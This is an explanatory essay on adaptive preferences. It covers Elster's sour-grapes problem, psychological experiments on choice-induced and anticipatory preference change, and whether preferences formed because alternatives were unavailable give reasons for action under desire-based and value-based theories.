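# Adaptive Preferences as Reasons for Action

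## What is an adaptive preference, and what is a reason for action?

In Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes, a hungry fox jumps at a bunch of grapes, fails to reach it, and walks away remarking that the grapes are sour. Philosophers often use the story to illustrate an *adaptive preference*, which is a preference that someone has at least partly because an alternative is out of reach, or because she believes it is. The human cases in the literature range from small disappointments to the acceptance of poverty and subordination that Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made famous. These cases interest philosophers because we ordinarily assume that a person's wanting something counts in favour of her pursuing it, and it is less clear that this holds when she wants the thing only because she could not have something else.

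The standard name for the phenomenon comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Elster raised a problem for utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most welfare, which many utilitarians measure by how far people get what they want. By that measure, the fox in the fable loses nothing if he is kept out of the vineyard, since he thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks so because he is convinced that he will never eat them, and so, as Elster argues in the title chapter, *Sour grapes* (2016 edition), it is hard to justify keeping him out by appealing to his preferences. Elster had already made this argument against every variety of utilitarianism in an essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). In his preface to Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton adds that if the fox's wants adapted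 without limit, he would end up satisfied whatever anyone did, and the principle of satisfying his wants would give no guidance.

### What changed in the fox?

The fable leaves it unclear what has happened to the fox, because quite different changes could lie behind the same remark.

The fox may have acquired a false belief about the grapes, which is how most people tell the story. In La Fontaine's French version, the grapes look ripe and have red skins, but the fox says they are too green. He still likes sweet grapes as much as he did before. His mistake is about this bunch, and tasting them would correct it.

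Or his taste may have changed. He knows exactly how sweet the grapes are, but grapes that sweet are now too sour for him, and tasting them would only confirm his view.

He may instead have changed only his ranking. He grants that the grapes are sweet and that he would enjoy the flavour, but he no longer ranks eating them above going without. A change of taste usually changes the ranking too, but a ranking can change on its own, as when a person gives up an ambition while her sense of what it would have been like stays the same.

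Holton remarks that the fable doesn't quite fit Elster's topic, because a fox who calls sweet grapes sour is simply wrong. The fox could instead have stopped wanting the grapes or, better still, come to want not to eat them. Losing the desire would leave him with one less frustrated desire, whereas wanting not to eat the grapes would give him a desire that he satisfies by walking away.

If a false belief is doing the work, there is nothing very special about the case. Preferences that rest on mistakes are suspect however they came about, and the remedy is to correct the mistake. The problem peculiar to adaptive preferences begins with the fox who has his facts right. (Real people presumably mix the three. Someone who loses a flat to another buyer may start to exaggerate the traffic noise and also, quite separately, go off the idea of living in town.)

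### Preferences and the feasible set

A *preference*, in the strict sense, is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation, not a belief about matters of fact. It is subjective in that it belongs to an agent, so "Maria prefers tea to coffee" may be true whether or not tea is better. And it is comparative, unlike a desire for a single thing. Philosophers who write about adaptation often use the word more loosely, to cover plain desires too.

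The *feasible set* consists of the options that a person can attain, or believes she can attain. In the textbook picture of choice, a person ranks all the alternatives independently of which ones are feasible, and picks the highest-ranked feasible one. When a preference is adaptive, feasibility affects the ranking itself. More exactly, a preference is adaptive if the unavailability of some alternative, or the person's belief that it is unavailable, is at least part of the explanation of why she has the preference.

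Under this definition, believing that an option is unavailable is enough, so a fox who overlooks the ladder behind the wall can adapt as thoroughly as a fox who has no ladder. Adaptation also comes in degrees, since unavailability may explain a preference wholly or only in small part. Nobody can tell from the content of a preference that it is adaptive. If one fox ranks blackberries above grapes because he never cared for grapes, and another does so because he gave up on them, only the second has an adaptive preference.

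The fable describes a change in preference, since the fox wanted the grapes and then did not. But limits can also shape a preference from the start. A girl who grows up in a town where no woman has ever flown a plane may never want to be a pilot. Elster allows for both cases, and calls the first adaptive preference change and the second adaptive preference formation. Formation is much harder to establish. With a change, one can compare what the person wanted before and after. The girl had no earlier ambition, so one has to estimate what she would have wanted if flying had been open to her, and she might have had no interest in planes anyway.

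Adaptation can also work on either end of the ranking. A person may *downgrade* what she cannot have or *upgrade* what she can. If only two options are in view these look the same, since in both cases the attainable thing ends up on top. A third option separates them. Write A ≻ B for "A ranks above B", and suppose that the fox starts with

grapes ≻ plums ≻ blackberries,

where the grapes are out of reach and the blackberries are not, and where nothing happens to his opinion of plums. If he downgrades the grapes, he may end with plums ≻ blackberries ≻ grapes. If he upgrades the blackberries, he may end with blackberries ≻ grapes ≻ plums. Either way he now prefers blackberries to grapes. But the downgrading fox has only lost an enthusiasm. The upgrading fox has gained one, and would turn down plums for the sake of it. Sour grapes is a story about downgrading, and it has perhaps given the whole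 family a worse name than it deserves.

Some writers define the term more widely, so that it covers any preference a person forms in response to past choices and available options. This would include a man's love of rye bread if he loves it because his grandmother baked it every week. On the narrower definition, his love of rye bread is adaptive only if the lack of some other bread helps to explain it.

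### Changes that resemble adaptation

Plenty of preferences change without adapting, and some people keep their old preferences while behaving as though they had changed them.

A similar phenomenon is *character planning*, in which a person deliberately reshapes her own wants, for instance to fit what she can have. Holton gives the examples of Stoic and Buddhist practitioners, who work at having desires that fit the world. The fox's desires, by contrast, change to fit his circumstances through a causal mechanism he is unaware of. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* likewise presents Elster's adaptation as a non-conscious reaction to cognitive dissonance, a painful state that comes from wanting what one cannot get. Elster reserves the word "adaptive" for this non-conscious process, and thinks the difference between it and character planning bears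 on whether a want is autonomous. The broader definition also includes the Stoic's new wants, because unavailability partly explains why he set about acquiring them.

In *precommitment*, a person changes his options to suit his wants, rather than changing his wants to suit his options as the fox does. Ulysses, for example, had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. This reversal is why Elster presents *Sour Grapes* as the converse of his earlier book on Ulysses.

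*Learning from experience* also changes preferences. A man might move from the city to a farm and find after two years that he likes early mornings and dislikes crowds. If he prefers the farm because of what he learned about farms and himself, the preference is not adaptive, even if he could not have moved back. A rough test is to imagine that he could now return to the city. A preference based on what he learned should survive, while one that depended on the city being unavailable may well fade. The test is rough because habit can preserve an adaptive preference long after its cause has gone, and because the same two years may have both taught him something and resigned him to farm life.

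Some people want a thing more because they cannot have it. A job, for example, appeals to them less once they have the offer. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, calls such preferences counteradaptive. Like the fox's preference, they violate the textbook assumption that preferences are independent of the feasible set. But here being unable to have something raises its rank instead of lowering it, which guarantees frustration, whereas the fox's adaptation prevents it.

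*Addiction* differs from all of these in its cause. A smoker craves cigarettes because of what previous cigarettes have done to him. Unlike the fox, he wants them more when he can't have them, at least for a while.

Finally, a person may *make the best of bad options* while still wanting more. A tenant who would love a garden rents a flat without one because she cannot afford a home that has one. She has chosen the best option in a poor feasible set, but her ranking has not changed, and she would look for a home with a garden if her rent budget doubled. Her neighbour, who signed the same lease, also once wanted a garden but has an adapted preference and genuinely would not take one now.

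The two tenants show why it matters that preferences are states of mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, with no reference to anything mental. On such a definition, we could not distinguish the woman who still longs for a garden from the one who does not, so long as gardens stay out of reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely declined to go that far, and anyone who thinks adaptation is real must also reject the definition.

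### Reasons for action

The word "reason" is ambiguous, which causes particular trouble here. The reason why the fox prefers blackberries may be psychological, namely that he could not reach the grapes. But explaining his preference in this way is different from saying what reason he has to go and pick some blackberries.

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. Rain is a reason for Ana to take an umbrella even if she has not looked out of the window. A *motivating reason* is a consideration in light of which someone acts. If Ana mistakes the sound of her neighbour's hose for rain and takes her umbrella, her motivating reason is that it is raining, even though there is no rain to count in favour of taking it. Adaptive preferences plainly do motivate people, so the dispute is about normative reasons.

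Most normative reasons are *defeasible*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh them or further facts can cancel them. Suppose Ben has promised to meet a friend for lunch. If his daughter breaks her arm that morning, the promise still counts for something (he owes the friend a call and an apology), but his reason to take her to the hospital outweighs it. If the friend calls to release him from the promise, it no longer gives him a reason to go. The two kinds of defeat are easy to confuse because Ben misses lunch in both cases. The difference matters a great deal for adaptive preferences, because a critic may think that an adaptive preference gives a weak reason that better ones usually outweigh, or that it gives no reason in the first place.

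A *prudential reason* is one that concerns the agent's own well-being. If your tooth will get worse without treatment, you have a prudential reason to see the dentist. The fact that the dentist is waiting and has turned other patients away is also a reason to go, but not a prudential one. Most discussion of adaptive preferences concerns prudential reasons, because the usual suspicion is that someone who has adapted is settling for a life that is worse for her.

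*Rational deliberation* is the weighing of reasons for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes agents as assessing the considerations for and against their possible actions, each from her own first-person point of view. For example, a student with a free evening might compare her essay deadline with the pleasure of a film and conclude that she should write. If she then writes, she has acted on her deliberation. If she goes to the film instead, she has shown weakness of will, which is a failure of rationality even though she weighed her reasons faultlessly. Deliberation takes a set of feasible options for granted, since nobody deliberates about whether to do what she is sure she cannot do. It is therefore unobjectionable for feasibility to influence a person's choices. If anything needs defending, it is the influence of feasibility on the wants she brings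 to those choices.

A preference can be related to reasons in two ways. There may be reasons *for* having it, as an instrument's mellow tone is a reason to prefer that instrument. The preference may also *give* a reason, as somebody's preferring the instrument may count in favour of her buying one. What caused the preference is a separate, psychological question, and the answer does not show, without further argument, whether there are reasons for the preference or whether it gives any.

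### The trombonist

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey argues that if the typical examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. An example that involves little besides adaptation helps in judging such a claim. A woman wants to play the trumpet, but her lips cannot form the embouchure, or mouth position, that it requires, and she comes to prefer the trombone.

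Suppose she has no false beliefs about either instrument, such as that trumpets are shrill. She now ranks the trombone higher, and would choose it today even if she were offered both instruments and had the lips to play either. In this she differs from the tenant without a garden, who is making the best of things. Nobody has oppressed or deceived her, and the trombone is a good instrument to play. The example therefore lacks most of what makes people uneasy about adaptation to hardship, leaving only the fact that she prefers one thing because she could not have another.

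Her new preference can affect what she has reason to do when she chooses between the trombone and another instrument she can still play. It isn't needed to explain choosing the trombone over the trumpet, because she cannot play the trumpet and might have taken up the trombone as a second best without changing her ranking. But suppose she has the money and the evenings for only one instrument, and could learn the piano just as easily. Before the trouble with her lips, she ranked the piano above the trombone. Now she ranks the trombone above both the piano and the trumpet. If her present preference gives her a reason, it favours the trombone. If the way she came by that preference cancels the reason, she has to decide on some other basis, perhaps the merits of the two instruments or her earlier ranking.

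Ordinarily, a person's preference for the trombone counts in favour of her buying one and practising it, though other reasons may outweigh it. This woman would not prefer the trombone if her lips had suited the trumpet. Does that change what she has reason to do?

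## Do people really come to want what they can get?

Because the trombonist is invented, we can suppose that her ranking changed while her beliefs about the instruments stayed the same. This is hard to establish with real people. Psychologists usually ask people to rate some things, let them choose or tell them what they can expect to get, and compare ratings. A difference may mean that someone now ranks the options differently, but it may also mean that she has new beliefs about them, or that she is only describing them differently, perhaps to seem consistent.

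### Liking what one has chosen

Much of this research grew out of an experiment that Jack Brehm reported in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Brehm told 225 women students at the University of Minnesota that they were doing consumer research, and had them rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, most of them could choose between two of the products. Brehm boxed up the chosen product, put it with the student's belongings, and later asked her to rate all eight again.

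Some students had initially rated the two articles close together, and others had rated them two or three points apart. Among students who read nothing further about the articles, those with a close choice raised their rating of the chosen one by 0.26 points and lowered their rating of the rejected one by 0.66, after Brehm corrected for the drift he expected in any repeated rating. Their combined shift was 0.92 points, compared with 0.62 for students with an easier choice, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among students who had read about the articles' good and bad points, the combined shift was 0.79 points after a close choice and 0.11 after an easier one, which was a significant difference. Thirty students received an article as a gift, without choosing, and by the same corrected measure they liked it no better afterwards.

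Brehm explained the shift with cognitive dissonance theory, which his supervisor Leon Festinger had developed. Once a student has taken the toaster, everything good about the radio counts against her choice. This conflict is uncomfortable, and she can reduce it by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the radio. When the choice is close, the rejected item has more good points, so the shift should be bigger.

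The fox's case is different because he never turned the grapes down. Brehm's students also had no chance of getting the articles that he neither offered nor gave them, and their ratings of those articles hardly changed (an average of +0.05 points for articles they had read nothing about, and −0.07 for the others). The students may never have strongly wanted these articles, but there is no sign here that being unable to have something was enough to lower its rating. Even the articles they rejected did not come to seem undesirable. In the close choices without further reading, the ratings of rejected articles fell from 5.23 to about 4.6 on the 8-point scale.

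### A shift with no change of preference

Later researchers added the chosen item's rise to the rejected item's fall and called the total the *spread*. For about fifty years they took a positive spread as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences. Keith Chen and Jane Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), objected that a positive spread will appear even if nobody's preferences change, provided that ratings are slightly inaccurate and choices depend at least partly on what people like.

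Suppose that 100 people rate two posters, A and B, and all of them give both posters a 6. These ratings are a little off, because half the people would accurately rate A at 7 and B at 5, and the other half the reverse. Each person then chooses the poster she likes better and rates both again, this time accurately, for simplicity.

| People | Real liking throughout (A, B) | First rating (A, B) | Choice | Second rating (A, B) |
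|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7, 5 | 6, 6 | A | 7, 5 |
| 50 | 5, 7 | 6, 6 | B | 5, 7 |

Although nobody's liking has changed, the average rating appears to rise from 6 to 7 for the chosen poster and fall from 6 to 5 for the rejected one. This 2-point spread comes from sorting the ratings by what people chose; posters A and B each still average 6. If a quarter of each group had picked the poster they liked less, the spread would be 1 point, and if everyone had chosen by coin toss, it would disappear.

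Chen and Risen find the same mistake in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Children picked one of two stickers they apparently liked equally, then chose between the rejected sticker and a third. They took the rejected one only 37 per cent of the time, and the experimenters compared this with the 50 per cent they expected if the children had not changed their minds. But suppose a child picks sticker A over B, and then chooses between B and C. If her first choice reflects her tastes, her ranking is A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B, and two of these three put C above B. So we should expect children to choose B about a third of the time even if their preferences haven't changed.

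To test the objection, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose after the first ranking and half after the second. The average spread was 2.20 places for students who chose after the first ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after the second, even though the latter had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause it. The difference was not statistically significant. In a second study, 100 students knew for certain that they would get the print they chose, and the spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference that just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06). Calculated from the reported means and variation, the differences in the two studies were about 0.15 and 0.38 standard deviations.

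Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), show that the theorem supporting Chen and Risen's argument is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in a particular case. The error matters less than it might seem, because the students who chose last did show a spread, which their later choice cannot have produced.

### What remains without the artefact

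If participants rank the options twice before choosing, researchers can estimate the artefact and subtract it. Researchers can also avoid the artefact by using choices that don't reveal what people already like. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) asked participants to choose between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up for two milliseconds. Only nonsense strings of letters appeared, so the choices could not reflect existing preferences. Participants still raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer chose for them. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used *choice blindness*, in which an experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one she rejected, and also concluded that choices can affect later preferences.

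The effect is smaller than psychologists used to think. Keise Izuma and Kou Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four results from designs that dealt with the artefact and got an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of conventional experiments. They noted that the blind-choice result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is a more lenient standard. Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 artefact-free studies with 2,191 participants and estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that selective publication explained it. If 0.40 is read as a difference between two groups, a randomly picked chooser would show more spread than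 a randomly picked non-chooser about 61 times in 100.

Choosing something probably makes people rate it a little higher, but the effect may not occur everywhere. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered online experiment with real incentives, found no support for it in decisions under risk. The odds and payoffs in a gamble may leave less room for reinterpretation than a holiday does, or people may answer more carefully when their answers cost them money. If the second explanation is right, some of the effect elsewhere is a change in what people report rather than in what they prefer.

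The blind-choice experiment also helps rule out the possibility that people change their ratings because they learn more about the options. Someone struggling to choose between a toaster and a radio may notice things about them that she had missed, and her new ratings then reflect what she learned. Participants can't learn anything about Greece from a string of nonsense letters. But a participant who picked Greece might infer from her choice that she already liked it. Psychologists call this kind of inference, from what people do to what they like, self-perception. Her new preference would then start with a false belief about her own tastes.

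Dissonance itself is also less well supported than the ratings. In another classic experiment, people who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion are supposed to move towards the essay's view more than people who are given no choice. A recent replication across many laboratories did not find that difference. Willem Sleegers, Florian van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discuss what one may conclude from such a failure. The failed replication doesn't refute the free-choice results, but it should make us hesitant to explain them by the discomfort Festinger described.

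### Unlikely, settled and failed

How people react when circumstances remove an option matters more for adaptive preferences. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, gave 288 people one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a clear win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans rated Bush higher the more likely he seemed to win, and Democrats rated Gore lower the less likely he seemed to win. Republicans even rated Gore higher as his chances improved. Democrats' ratings of Bush also rose with his chances, but not significantly, and nonpartisans' ratings did not shift.

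In Kay and colleagues' second study, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a small or very large change in tuition fees. A very large rise seemed less bad the more likely it was, and a very large cut seemed less good the less likely it was. Likelihood made no difference for small changes. The test statistics Kay and colleagues report imply that the interaction between likelihood and how much people had at stake accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance left after the other effects (a partial eta squared of 0.06), both in the tuition study and in the ratings of Bush.

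Each person in these studies saw one forecast and gave one set of ratings, so the researchers inferred changes in preference from differences between groups and did not observe them directly. The forecasts may also have affected the ratings by changing what people believed about the options. A student who hears that a steep fee rise is 80 per cent likely may suspect that the university badly needs the money, and a voter may take Bush's lead as a sign that other people have seen something in him. Kay and colleagues were aware of this problem with the voter study and designed the tuition study partly to avoid it. They also collected the students' answers anonymously, which makes it less likely that students were merely saying what looked good.

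Stakes seem to matter in other studies too. Kay and colleagues describe a lottery experiment by Pyszczynski (1982) in which people with better odds found the prize more attractive than those with worse odds, but only when the prize was large. They also report that McGuire and McGuire (1991) found no such effect for events such as a rise in ticket prices for sports, and suggest that the students did not care enough about those events. This is plausible and fits the tuition results. But people may also react in the opposite way. According to theories of scarcity and *reactance*, which is resistance to a loss of freedom, people want a thing more as it becomes harder to get, like the counteradaptive job applicant.

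People may also adjust further once an expected change arrives. Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the first days after it took effect than just before, and Laurin found the same pattern among Ontarians with a smoking ban and Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. They all knew the change was coming, so learning of it cannot explain the shift, and a few days is little time to discover that life without bottled water is tolerable. However, researchers cannot randomly assign some people to experience an inauguration and others not to. Kay and colleagues objected that in earlier election studies, news coverage and the candidates' conduct might have changed people's opinions between the two surveys. Laurin's short intervals reduce this problem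 but do not eliminate it.

In the Association for Psychological Science's press release *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), Laurin says that we "find ways of twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better about it". If so, people may first change what they believe about the ban, or which of its effects they focus on, and their preferences would then follow. The size of the shift also seems to depend on the issue. According to the Association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights in the United States grew in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling, whereas the Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

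The nearest experimental match to the fox's situation is someone who tries for something and fails. In a Scientific American article, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, Hallgeir Sjåstad explains that failure might make success look more attractive, like the greener grass on the other side of the fence, or less attractive, like the grapes. Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested these two predictions in six experiments with 1,304 participants. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Vilde Pedersen, 2020) summarises the experiments. In five of them, participants received randomly assigned good or poor feedback on a practice trial of a cognitive test, and in the other the feedback was about their academic performance. Those who received poor feedback expected less happiness from a future success.

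### When the option comes back

Sjåstad and his colleagues asked participants to predict how happy success would make them. When the researchers later told everyone that they had got a top score on the real test, the people who had first received poor feedback were just as happy as the rest. They had underestimated how good success would feel. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can be mistaken about what they can't get, like the fox about the grapes, but weaker evidence that they change how they rank their options, as the trombonist does.

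A free-choice experiment cannot easily show whether a change of preference reverses. If Brehm had offered his students a swap at the end, most would presumably have declined, since they had already chosen the toaster over the radio. Testing for reversal requires people who wanted the unavailable option more, lost it, and then got another chance at it. Even then, dissonance theory does not give a clear prediction. LibreTexts' *Post-Decisional Dissonance* describes dissonance as greater when a choice is hard to undo. Restoring the option should therefore remove some of the pressure to play it down, but a person who has already changed her mind may have no motive to change it back.

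There is little evidence about how long these changes in preference last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which Sharot and colleagues asked 39 undergraduates to rate 80 holiday destinations and choose between similar ones. They found that the effect of choosing was still present three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubt that the study establishes this, because the comparison condition relied on choices that participants made three years after the first session, which may have been more or less erratic than the original ones. Sharot and colleagues also reported a significant difference between the two conditions immediately after the choices, but not at three years.

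Adaptation to hardship may last for decades and involves things that matter far more to people than posters or holidays. The experiments make it credible that a mechanism of the right kind exists, but we can't infer from an average shift of 0.40 standard deviations after one choice how far a person's wants will move over twenty years of having no choice. Small shifts might accumulate, or they might level off once the discomfort has gone. Disabled people's ratings of their own quality of life cover long periods, but a high rating could likewise reflect a changed preference, a new belief or simply a good life. Comparing ratings before and after also doesn't help us study preferences that limits have shaped from the start.

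## Do preferences give reasons for action at all?

The trombonist's new preference gives her a reason to buy a trombone rather than a piano only if preferences can give reasons for action at all, and philosophers disagree about whether they can. If wanting something never gives anyone a reason to pursue it, her preference would give her no reason to buy the trombone even if it weren't adaptive.

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Derek Parfit (2001) distinguishes *desire-based theories*, on which all our reasons for action come from our desires or aims, from *value-based theories*, on which they come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. Because most of what we want is worth having, both views imply that we usually have some reason to do what we want. But they differ over what that reason is, and often over its strength. On most desire-based theories, the more strongly someone wants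 a thing, the more reason she has to pursue it. On value-based theories, the strength of her reason depends on how worthwhile the thing is. The theories therefore differ about the trombonist's reasons, since her ranking of the instruments has changed but the instruments have not.

### Reasons from present desires

Philosophers often call desire-based theories Humean, after David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Christoph Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines the doctrine behind this remark as the claim that people can be more or less rational in choosing means to their ends, but not in having the ends themselves.

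In the simplest version of the theory, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it might help to fulfil one of her present desires. Mark Schroeder defends a more careful version in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). As Sylvan and Chang present it in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Practical Reason*, when there is a reason for someone to do something, this is because doing it would help to fulfil some of her desires. In Schroeder's example, Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. The reason is a fact about the party, and Ronnie's desire explains why that fact is a reason for him. Similarly, the trombonist's reason to visit a shop may be that it sells trombones, and her preference explains why that is a reason to go.

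Neither version mentions where a desire came from. Suppose a second woman has always preferred the trombone to the piano, as strongly as the trombonist does now, and their other desires are the same. On a desire-based theory, the two women have the same reason to buy a trombone. A desire theorist who wanted to treat them differently would have to add a condition, for instance that a desire gives no reason if it arose because something else was unavailable.

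Such a condition is hard to justify from within the theory. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* sets out four popular arguments for the desire-based view, two of which come from Bernard Williams. Williams held that all reasons are *internal*, meaning that they depend on motivations the person already has or could reach from those by sound deliberation. He argued that people must sometimes be able to act for the reasons they have, so a reason must at least be able to explain an action. He also doubted that someone who believes he has a reason to act could be believing anything other than that he would be motivated to act after deliberating rationally.

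A third argument starts from the idea that a genuine reason must motivate a person to some degree, at least if someone presents it to her in the right way. A fourth appeals to naturalism: reasons and desires both seem to exert a kind of pull on us, so desires are a good candidate for explaining how reasons fit into the natural world.

An adapted preference meets these standards as well as any other preference. It moves the trombonist to act, explains why she is in the shop, and has whatever pull desires have. Its history makes no difference here. The desire theorist can add a clause that excludes adapted preferences, but will need a further argument for it, perhaps one about autonomy.

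Adaptation can also take reasons away. Suppose a surgeon offers to reshape the trombonist's lips so that she can play the trumpet. When she still longed to play it, she had a strong desire-based reason to accept. Now she would choose the trombone even if she could play both, so she has no desire-based reason to accept unless some other desire supports the operation. Elster's complaint about utilitarianism applies here too, since a fox who has stopped wanting grapes has no desire-based reason to look for a ladder.

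### Cyanide and agony

Philosophers test desire-based theories with strange desires. Suppose a chemist who is otherwise content with her life has a sudden urge to drink the cyanide on her bench. On the simple theory, she has a reason to drink it, but her wish to stay alive gives her a much stronger reason not to. Many people would say the urge gives her no reason at all. Schroeder replies that we tend to deny that a reason exists when it is too weak to be worth mentioning. He also denies that stronger desires always give stronger reasons, so he can say that even a violent urge gives her only a very weak reason. This makes the result easier to accept, but it also means the desire itself determines less about how strong her reason is.

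Agony raises the opposite problem, because the person seems to have a reason but lacks the desire. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, Ruth Chang describes how he would choose torture next Tuesday over a hangnail on Wednesday. He knows how much torture hurts, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. If all reasons come from present desires, he seems to have no reason to avoid the torture. Parfit thought he plainly does, and that the reason is how painful it will be.

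Sylvan and Chang report that Humeans respond to such objections in different ways. Some, including Schroeder, try to show that their theory does give people reasons to look after themselves. Others accept that it sometimes doesn't, and try to explain away our intuition that people always have such reasons. Nobody is actually indifferent to Tuesdays, but resignation can have a similar effect. A man who has given up hope of a knee operation may stop caring about the pain he will be in next year, and it would be odd if that removed his reason to stay on the waiting list.

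### What would a better-informed person want?

Most desire theorists appeal to what a person would want under improved conditions, rather than to whatever she happens to want. For Williams, as Heathwood explains, this means what she would want after deliberating in light of all the relevant facts, with a vivid appreciation of what each option would be like, and in keeping with a few modest rules, such as wanting efficient means to one's ends. For Richard Brandt, the desires that matter are those that survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, his term for a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts her desires with the relevant information.

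The chemist would probably lose the urge to drink cyanide after vividly imagining the few minutes that would follow. Indifference to agony on future Tuesdays is harder to remove this way, because the man in Parfit's example already has his facts right. Idealising desires therefore helps the desire theorist more with the cyanide case than with the agony case.

It also rules out the preference of the fox who mistakenly believes that the grapes are sour, since correcting his belief would restore his appetite. The trombonist has no such mistake to correct. Whether her preference would survive depends on how she reacts when she vividly imagines life with each instrument, which can't be known in advance. She might remember how much she enjoyed playing a tune and its harmony at once, and go back to ranking the piano higher. Or she might picture herself in the back row of an orchestra and want the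 trombone even more.

One fact she could consider is how she came to have the preference. On these theories, Parfit explains, a fact is relevant if knowing it might affect a person's motivation. So if learning that she likes the trombone only because of her lips would put her off it, her preference is not an informed one. The origin of a preference can therefore matter on an idealised theory, but only if learning about it would change what the person wants. If it wouldn't, the preference still gives her a reason.

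On Fehige's account, to want something is, roughly, to be such that one would be pleased if one fully represented it to oneself. But a woman who believes that something is out of reach may find the thought of it sad, even though "deep in her heart" she is still enthusiastic about it. Fehige suggests asking whether, in a cool hour when nothing else was disturbing her, the thought of having the thing would please her more than the thought of not having it. By this test, some people who appear to have lost a desire have only stopped enjoying the thought of its object. The fox may still want the grapes but find it unpleasant to think about them, in which case he would still have his reason to look for a ladder.

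More ambitious theories appeal to the preferences of a person who knows everything about all the lives she could lead. David Sobel objected to these theories in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). We can learn what some lives are like only by living them, and what they are like depends partly on our not having lived the others. If the informed person tries the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, and regains all her memories at the end, we have little idea how she would react and little reason to trust her reaction. She might even come to regard her ordinary self as we regard someone with severe brain damage, and think that self would be better off dead.

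Connie Rosati made a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What someone notices and feels when she imagines a life depends on her personality, so no single person can appreciate every life as someone living it would. If someone's personality had changed enough to come close, her judgments might have no authority for the original person.

These objections are especially serious for adapted preferences, because adaptation changes the perspective from which a person imagines her options. The trombonist today and the disappointed trumpeter she was two years ago could receive the same information and react differently to it. If we have to decide which of them to idealise, we need a criterion that does not depend on what an idealised person would want. The problem is less pressing in practice, because the trombonist could take a few lessons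 on each instrument and learn most of what bears on this choice without getting to know every life open to her.

### Reasons from value

Value theorists think that both the actual and the idealised versions are wrong about where reasons come from. Warren Quinn described a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything. Chang compares such an urge to the state of a drinks machine that dispenses a can when someone puts in a dollar. The urge explains what the man does but doesn't justify it. If wanting is only an urge of this kind, it is hard to see how it could give anyone a reason, including the chemist with an urge to drink cyanide.

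The value theorist's main argument applies to more ordinary desires too. If a man says he is saving money because he wants a boat, we can ask why he wants a boat, and then why he wants whatever he hopes to get from having one. On a desire-based theory, his answers must end with something he wants for its own sake and has no reason to want. The value theorist asks how a desire the man has no reason to have can give him a reason to act. Parfit concluded, in a passage Heathwood quotes, that desire-based theories are "built on sand". A value theorist can instead end with something good about sailing, which gives the man a reason both to want the boat and to save for it.

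This argument counts no more against adaptive preferences than against others. The trombonist's lips explain her preference for the trombone without justifying it, but the woman who has always preferred the trombone is no better able to justify hers. If she has no reason for her preference, having always had it does not give her one, and if the trombone's tone is a reason to prefer it, it is a reason for both of them.

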